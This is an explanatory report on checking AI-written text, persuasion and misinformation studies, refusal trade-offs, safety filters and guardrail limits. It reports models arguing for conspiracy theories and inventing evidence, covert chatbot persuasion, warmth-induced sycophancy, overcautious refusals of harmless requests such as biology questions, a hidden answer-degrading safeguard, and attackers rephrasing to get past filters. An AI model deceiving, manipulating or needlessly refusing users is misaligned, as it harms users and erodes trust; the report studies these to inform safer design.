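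Studies that count all the time spent on notes mostly find a modest saving. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent about 73 seconds less per patient on notes during their shift when they used an AI scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. In both studies, doctors chose whether to use the scribes, so part of the difference may reflect who used them and when.

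*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that typing 248 finished notes would take about 17 hours and reading the AI drafts about three. But the clinicians also added 18,140 words that were missing from the drafts. Typing those words at the same speed would take nearly six hours, about twice as long as reading the drafts.

### Models that check models

If people don't have time to check the text, a second model could do it. This can take very little computing time when the evidence is at hand. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, used a small model to compare 2,015 reports by coding assistants with the material they were based on. A typical error would be a report that all tests had passed when the log recorded two failures. On one specialised chip, the model screened all the reports in about 68 seconds. It flagged 788 of the 1,014 faulty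 reports and raised 87 false alarms.

Checking is harder when the second model has to rely on its own knowledge or reasoning. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The stronger the model that wrote an answer, the less often the others detected its errors. Stronger checkers were generally better, but sometimes only slightly so on the easiest and hardest problems. The models tested are now old, but the difficulty may well persist if the models that write and check answers improve together.

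A checking model may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks, especially if the two learned from similar data. Suppose a system gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a checker misses 20% of planted errors in a test. If it missed the same share of the system's own errors, 1% of all answers would be wrong and go unnoticed. But if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system and misses 60% of its errors, the figure is 3%. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots create false confidence, because each approval looks like independent evidence. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested also can't catch a mistake that a model repeats.

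The remedy is to use checks that fail for different reasons. For risky software changes, Bhati suggests combining automatic code analysis, human-written tests, review by whoever is responsible for that part of the program, and a trial release to a few users. In legal work, searching a database of real cases can expose an invented one even if every model classifies it as real.

People can also use automatic checks to choose which reports to read. Half of the reports that Gong and Chen screened were faulty, far more than one would hope for in practice. If only 5% were faulty and the model performed equally well, it would flag about 12% of all reports. A person who read only those would see 78% of the faulty ones, and about 1.3% of the unread reports would be faulty.

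## How fluent and accurate text can be used to mislead or harm

Misuse means using a system to deceive or injure other people. Checking helps people who want a text to be true, but it does nothing to stop a user who wants to deceive someone, because that user cares only whether readers believe the text.

### Three kinds of misuse

| Kind of misuse | Invented example | Is the text true? | Effect of greater accuracy |
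|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | A message telling voters that their polling station has moved, when it hasn't | No | Lowers the risk if the model declines to lie |
| Misleading selection | A leaflet about three people who fell ill after a vaccination, which omits that a million had it and that three in a million fall ill in any week | Yes | Little protection, since every statement is already true |
| Harmful instructions | Working directions for disabling a hospital's computers | Yes | Raises the risk |

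Writing false text is not always misuse, and neither is persuading people. Novelists write things that are false, and a charity can win donations without deceiving anyone by explaining accurately what the money buys.

A model can decline to lie only if it recognises the lie. Suppose it recognises a share r of the false claims that users ask it to argue for, and declines in a share d of those cases. The share of the requested lies that it writes is then

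1 − r × d

If d is 90%, raising r from 80% to 95% cuts this share from 28% to 14.5%. If d is zero, the model writes every lie it is asked for, whatever the value of r, and its knowledge may make the lies more plausible.

A more accurate model is more useful to someone seeking harmful instructions. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be right, and errors in them are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will give fully correct instructions 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. An expert could fix a faulty step, so the improvement helps novices most. Refusing to answer can protect against this misuse, but greater accuracy makes a failed refusal more dangerous.

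### Models that argue for falsehoods

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how much depends on a model's willingness to lie. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. These were the results when the instructions were to argue for the theory:

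| Model | Average change in belief | Share of the model's claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Standard GPT-4o was about as good at spreading belief in the theories as at reducing it. Telling it to be accurate cut its effect when spreading belief by roughly two-thirds and left its effect when reducing belief almost unchanged. In 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the model did not argue for the theory. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. The instruction gave GPT-4o no new facts, so the model must already have had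 much of the knowledge it needed to avoid the falsehoods.

The last four models in the table had explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, while the other three did so in 88% to 97%. All four were among the most capable models of their time, so capability alone did not make a model refuse to lie.

After the experiment, a model corrected the false claims it had made, and participants' belief fell below its starting level. But few victims of a real deception can expect an immediate correction that addresses each false claim. People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. Arguing against a theory raised the share of people willing to post against it by 22 percentage points. No model that argued for a theory raised the share willing to promote it by more than nine points.

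### Misleading with true statements

In the conversations where GPT-4o followed the instructions both to argue for the theory and to be accurate, it kept 64% of its usual effect on belief. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context. Making more false claims did not make a model more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro but had the largest estimated effect on belief.

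Spot-checking claims cannot catch paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because every claim checked will be true. The reviewer has to look for what the text leaves out.

Genuine material can also make a fake organization look credible. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operation used real researchers' names and misattributed academic research, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It also published a fake index of national sovereignty and used AI-written posts to attract people, according to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026).

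### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

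The researchers assigned each model one of eight strategies at random, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

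A model with web search then rated 466,769 of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
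| Selecting open models' replies for predicted persuasiveness | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling a large open model to fabricate information | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it used the facts-and-evidence strategy, and fewer than ten with the other strategies. Its accuracy fell from 78% with the other strategies to 62% with facts and evidence. At those rates, a listener who heard 25 claims instead of ten would hear about twice as many true statements (15.5 instead of 7.8) and more than four times as many false ones (9.5 instead of 2.2).

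The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because deliberate fabrication did not increase persuasion and, for a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is therefore not fixed. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This helps people who want to persuade honestly, but it also means that a persuader who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to lie.

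### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders. The models moved opinions on political issues by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, had researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not reliably make them more persuasive.

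The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

Listeners' suspicion that a persuader was lying had almost no relation to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

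The last experiment tested behaviour as well as opinion. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by about 21 pence. Fraudsters might try to use the same skill to get money for themselves.

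Among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the conversation.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political subject. A company that wanted to influence its users would first have to get them talking about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 American voters who used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

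In one experiment, one group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of a policy whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments moved support by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. A broader measure based on three questions did show a small effect of covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

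The chatbot had few openings to raise the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the policy, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. Most mentions were in passing. The sentences that named the policy ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing may explain another part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal, because users' behaviour determined who had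 a recent opening.

One open conversation with every 21st user would initially persuade as many people as eight weeks of covert argument with all users, according to the figures for the $1,500 proposal. But a chatbot cannot force people into such a conversation, and only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

Covert persuasion also carried a commercial risk, because users exposed to it found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Outsiders could detect a campaign by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for a political shift in its answers.

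The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do. The chatbot had instructions to be restrained, and the researchers did not train it to persuade. On the other hand, they chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, but add that even a small effect could decide a close election.

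### Misleading text that nobody intended

A model can also mislead people when everyone involved means well. Many developers train models to sound friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examines how this affects accuracy, using experiments first reported in 2025. The researchers rewrote the assistant's side of real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. Then they asked the models about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

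The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the subject. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

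Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, to rule out training itself as the cause. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, repeated part of this work and reached a different explanation. They trained three open models on about ten times as many conversations, and included a version with the tone of the replies unchanged. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the three question sets both teams used, accuracy fell by an average of about six points with both the warm and the unchanged replies. Shi and colleagues attributed much of the loss to the difference between the chatty training conversations and the single factual questions in the tests.

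Some of their other results suggest that tone matters too. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, with no training, cut its accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. When they trained the three open models on examples closer to the test questions, accuracy on TruthfulQA hardly changed, even with warm replies. But uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of honesty under pressure. When the tone suited the task (direct for mathematics, warm for emotional support), two models lost 6 to 8 points and the third gained 20.

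The two teams disagree about how much of the loss comes from warmth, and they used different models and amounts of data. Either way, a change meant to affect only style also affected the models' accuracy. A developer who adjusts a model's tone therefore needs to test its accuracy again, including on some questions from users who are upset or mistaken.

### The cost of making and checking misinformation

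Someone who produces misinformation on purpose can skip the checking that makes honest work expensive. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of writing misinformation with the cost of checking it. They used seven models to write 5,880 false or misleading articles on subjects such as health, politics and finance, and an AI agent with web search to check them. When the model did not refuse, an article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much.

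The ratio of checking cost to writing cost depended mainly on the price of the model that wrote the article. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive, cost 4.34 cents per article, and checking cost 3.6 times as much. Grok 4.1 Fast cost 0.13 cents per article, and checking cost 169 times as much. At the average prices, $1,000 pays for about 69,000 articles or about 5,600 checks, so a fact-checker with the same budget as the producer could check about 8% of the articles.

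Some articles were harder to check than a reader might expect from the price. The agent could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data. When a model turned a genuine article into a misleading one, most claims in the misleading version were often still well supported, which makes the distortion harder to find.

The cost ratio exaggerates the producer's advantage in other ways. A fact-checker can ignore articles that nobody reads, and one correction can address a thousand articles that repeat the same claim. The producer also has to find readers, which the cost of writing doesn't include.

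### Influence campaigns in practice

Finding readers was a large part of the work in two campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operatives ran a front called the Social Research Center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people, who apparently did not know who they were working for and did their research in good faith. Much of what the center published seems to have been the employees' own work. The operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they appeared to use it mostly to write reports for their superiors.

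The Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI found that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts.

Criminals also add AI to old methods such as romance scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators used both an automated chatbot and messages they wrote with ChatGPT, a combination OpenAI considered unusual. A chatbot can keep up many conversations at once.

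These cases show that misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how much harm it does. They may understate the harm, because OpenAI can observe ChatGPT accounts but not models that people run on their own computers, and the most successful campaigns may be undiscovered. But some of the evidence of success, including a claim to have drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, could be exaggerated, because it comes from the operatives' own reports and they had reason to impress their superiors.

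### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models helped beginners with laboratory tasks that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, since it is rarely safe or ethical to study harmful instructions by waiting for someone to use them. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

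Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could rule out only a large benefit. The results are compatible with the models changing the completion rate by a factor of anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.6.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. They also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked more often. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the result was also consistent with no effect.

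The models' errors seem to have been one obstacle. On one of the harder tasks, the models often got technical details wrong, and participants who used them requested the right materials no more often than those who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, participants with the models thought them less helpful than they had early on, while those without them had become more convinced that they were missing out.

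Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. If wrong details were part of what held the novices back, a more accurate model could help them more. The small difference in this trial is therefore weak evidence that current models would help as little.

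## Refusing harmful requests without refusing useful ones

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report that Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program written in Python. The model replied that it could not give instructions for harming any living being. Mistakes like this are a side effect of the training and filters that developers use to stop models from giving dangerous help to people who would misuse it.

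### Two error rates

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful content. A system that refuses everything has an over-refusal rate of 100% and a harmful compliance rate of zero. The overall share of refused requests is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't show whether the system refused the right ones.

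Many developers add a classifier, a smaller model that scores how dangerous each request is and blocks those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious. The table shows an invented classifier at three cut-offs, assuming that the main model answers every request the classifier lets through.

| Cut-off | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Malicious requests answered | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of blocked requests |
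|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 93% |
| Middle | 1% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 99% |
| Low | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 | 99,990 | 99.9% |

At the middle cut-off, the filter catches 99% of malicious requests and flags only 1% of harmless ones, yet about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless because malicious requests are so rare. The filter is still informative, since a blocked request is about 98 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But a company that banned everyone the filter flagged would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless request in 10,000 while catching as many malicious ones as before.

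These rates describe single requests, but an attacker can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a reason to watch for accounts that set off the filter repeatedly.

### Trade-offs within and between systems

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both error rates in 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a test that includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous:

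| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Qwen did better than Llama on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, although Llama and DeepSeek look like opposite ends of a trade-off.

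There can still be a trade-off within each system. A developer who makes a model more cautious will usually cause it to refuse more harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones. But a model that is better than another at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can have lower rates of both errors.

The correlation depends heavily on Airavata, though. Without it, the other models' published results give a correlation of about −0.4. That would also be a moderate trade-off between systems, but with so few models it could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that some models do much better than others on both measures, so a developer who reports a low rate of one error should also report the other.

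Harmful compliance was also harder to measure. When Al Hasan and Biswas used a second model to label the responses, the two sets of labels agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). They differed mainly on responses that gave partial help or added a warning. The newest models tested date from about the start of 2025, which is old by the standards of late 2026, and the study included none of the leading closed models.

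A model's average error rate can hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. On ToxiGen, a test about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata's rate of harmful compliance was 4.2% overall but 9.0% for prompts about people with mental disabilities.

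Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a much closer link between safety and helpfulness in agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The test consisted of 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests with a hidden danger. A user might ask the agent to free up disk space without mentioning that it must not delete important files. Refusing is not always the safe choice in such tasks. Refusing to send firefighters to a burning building, for instance, could be one of the most dangerous responses.

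Plaut trained four small open models to prefer safer behaviour, more helpful behaviour or both, in various orders. Other models scored each attempt at a task separately for safety and for helpfulness. Trained versions with higher average safety scores tended to have lower average helpfulness scores, and a line fitted to these averages accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once gave results on the same line, so it did not avoid the trade-off.

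Plaut compared versions of four models, all made with one training method, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas compared models from many developers. Plaut's training examples came from 27 models, and safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated in them (R² = 0.01). Some examples scored well on both, for instance when the agent looked up the relevant information and then offered the user a choice before acting. The trained models did not learn to do this consistently. The line may therefore reflect the training method and the size of the models rather than an unavoidable conflict.

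### Safe partial answers

When a model can't safely answer a request in full, it can still give whatever help doesn't enable harm, an approach called "safe completion". Suppose someone asks how to locate their partner's phone. The model could describe in general terms how people track phones, or it could explain how two people can agree to share their locations. The second response replaces the task with a safer one and helps with that in detail.

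Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, compared these approaches in 20 models. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Another model then judged whether each response was safe. For the ambiguous requests, the results were:

| Type of response | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 22% | 58% |
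| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Outright refusals made up the small remainder. General answers were judged unsafe at least as often as direct ones, so leaving out details is not a reliable safeguard. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without instructions can still reveal a useful weak point or strategy. But the models may have given direct answers mostly to the less dangerous requests, so the table doesn't prove that changing the task would make any given response safer by this much.

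The models were also inconsistent. Uppaal and colleagues gave them each ambiguous request in five wordings. All five responses were safe in 53% of cases and unsafe in 21%. In the remaining 25%, safety varied with the wording, so someone could get an unsafe response by rephrasing the request.

Models sometimes gave unsafe responses even when they could recognise the danger. When asked what kind of response would be appropriate for a request they had answered unsafely, they often chose a limited answer or a refusal, and GPT-5.4 did so more often than most. Better recognition of danger would therefore not by itself correct these failures.

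### Handing requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that passed requests about certain subjects to an older, less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately redirected almost all biology questions this way at launch. Anthropic expected many false alarms, but said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

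False alarms affected some subjects far more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general set of tests, most of them science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A system with a low overall rate of false alarms can therefore still be almost useless to people in one profession.

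Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports complaints from users that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

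Anthropic describes the change as partly a new boundary and partly a better classifier. A new boundary alone would let more harmful requests through, but a better classifier could reduce false alarms without doing so. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no before-and-after figures for the ones it misses. Outsiders can see that false alarms fell, but they can't tell how many more harmful requests, if any, now get through.

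Developers may tighten restrictions again when models become more capable. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking. The company reported fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, but more than with the weaker Opus 5.

When a filter flags a harmless request, the user loses less if a weaker model answers it than if the system refuses. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much as the stronger model's, the user loses a fifth of the value instead of all of it, which makes a broad filter easier to justify. However, the weaker model must be safe enough to answer whatever it receives, and users need to know that the switch has happened.

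Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plans for a different safeguard at Fable 5's launch, aimed at people using Claude to develop competing models. In these cases the system would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt, without switching models or informing the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if such cases are rare, a user who gets a poor answer can no longer be sure that the safeguard didn't cause it.

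### Access for vetted users

When harmful and legitimate requests use the same words, a developer can check who the user is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to models with fewer restrictions on biology.

Vetting works partly by lowering the base rate of malicious requests. If only one request in a million from vetted users were malicious, the filter in the first table, at its middle cut-off, would block about 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one it stopped, compared with about 100 for the general public. It therefore makes sense to filter vetted users less strictly.

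But vetting takes time, and it may exclude students, independent researchers and people at small institutions. It also does little to identify someone who has a real laboratory job and a hidden aim. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programmes for biological and chemical weapons. A government with such a programme could give its staff convincing credentials.

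### Removing dangerous material from training

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the filters and train away its refusals. The remaining option is to limit the dangerous skills the model acquires. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried this before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account. The company noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

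Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. For each task, the models received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of their choosing. Within three attempts, the version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model on 81.0%.

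Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the previous model, scored 33%. The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

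Removing material causes no false alarms, because the model doesn't have to judge anyone's request. But it weakens the model for everyone, including a company that wants to find the flaws in its own software before criminals do. Moonshot says it publishes capable models partly because such defenders need them. It also says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this comparison, because it relies on the company's internal test.

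The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested K3.1 Pro independently. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated networks built for testing attacks, and neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, so the result fits Moonshot's claim that its model trails the frontier by some months. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5, only to selected organisations, and the public version had filters against hacking. K3.1 Pro made similar skill available without either protection, and AISI points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

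### Where to set the threshold

Let K be the harm done by answering one malicious request, divided by the harm done by blocking one harmless request. Lowering a filter's cut-off is worthwhile if

K > additional harmless requests blocked / additional malicious requests stopped

In the first table, moving from the high to the middle cut-off blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests and stops 19 more malicious ones, so it is worthwhile if K is above about 470. Moving from the middle to the low cut-off blocks about 90,000 more harmless requests and stops 0.9 more malicious ones on average, so it is worthwhile only if K is above about 100,000.

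The case for a low cut-off is that some harms are severe enough to make K enormous. Suppose one answered malicious request in 100,000 leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people. Answering a malicious request then causes one death on average. If a false alarm annoys a user for a minute at most, even the low cut-off is easily justified. Anthropic made a similar argument for its broad biology filter, saying that misuse could be catastrophic and that its tests showed Fable 5 could give an attacker help unavailable anywhere else.

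People who favour a low cut-off can also point out that a developer can loosen a filter later, as Anthropic did after two months, but can't undo an attack. This argument is strongest when a model is new and nobody yet knows how much it could help an attacker.

False alarms can also lead to deaths. A patient may miss a warning sign because a system wouldn't discuss the symptoms, or a drug may arrive later because its developers couldn't use the best model. If one false alarm in 10,000 leads to a death, and an answered malicious request still leads to one on average, K is 10,000. The middle cut-off is better than the high one in this case, but the low cut-off does more harm than good. Deaths from delayed treatment are as irreversible as deaths from an attack, but they are much harder to trace to a filter, and the model's developer is less likely to be blamed for them.

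Unnecessary refusals also damage trust. Users who encounter too many may switch to a system with weaker safeguards, and use it even for requests where a safeguard would have protected them or others. If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, blocking the request prevents little harm, but harmless users still lose the help they needed. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A strict filter may therefore protect against a particular danger for only a few months, though defenders could use that time to fix many of the flaws that attackers would exploit.

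Nobody knows K precisely. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, while Anthropic's warning concerns a much stronger model and relies on the company's own assessments. Even so, K differs so much between subjects that a single cut-off for all of them would be a mistake. It is very high for a request to make a virus spread more easily, but low for a question about a child's rash, because a wrongful refusal could delay treatment and an answer is of little use to an attacker.

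## What can and cannot be guaranteed about generated text

Wherever a developer sets a filter's cut-off, the filter may pass some harmful text and block some useful text. The control problem is to ensure that a system writes everything permitted and nothing forbidden. A filter can meet either requirement alone by passing everything or blocking everything. For some rules it can meet both, and a theorem from November 2026 identifies which ones.

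### When a perfect guardrail exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a rule as a set of forbidden texts. A guardrail is a program that reads the user's prompt and the model's output and always reaches a verdict, either "block" or "pass". A perfect guardrail gives the right verdict on everything the model can write. The paper assumes that the model can write any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. A perfect guardrail then exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it.

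One direction of the proof is easy, because such an algorithm can serve as the guardrail. For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect guardrail and wants to know whether the rule forbids a particular text. They run the model on every prompt with every sequence of random choices, in a fixed order, until it writes that text. The search ends because the model can write any text. They then give the prompt and the text to the guardrail, and its verdict is the answer. A perfect guardrail therefore provides the algorithm, even if it is a language model.

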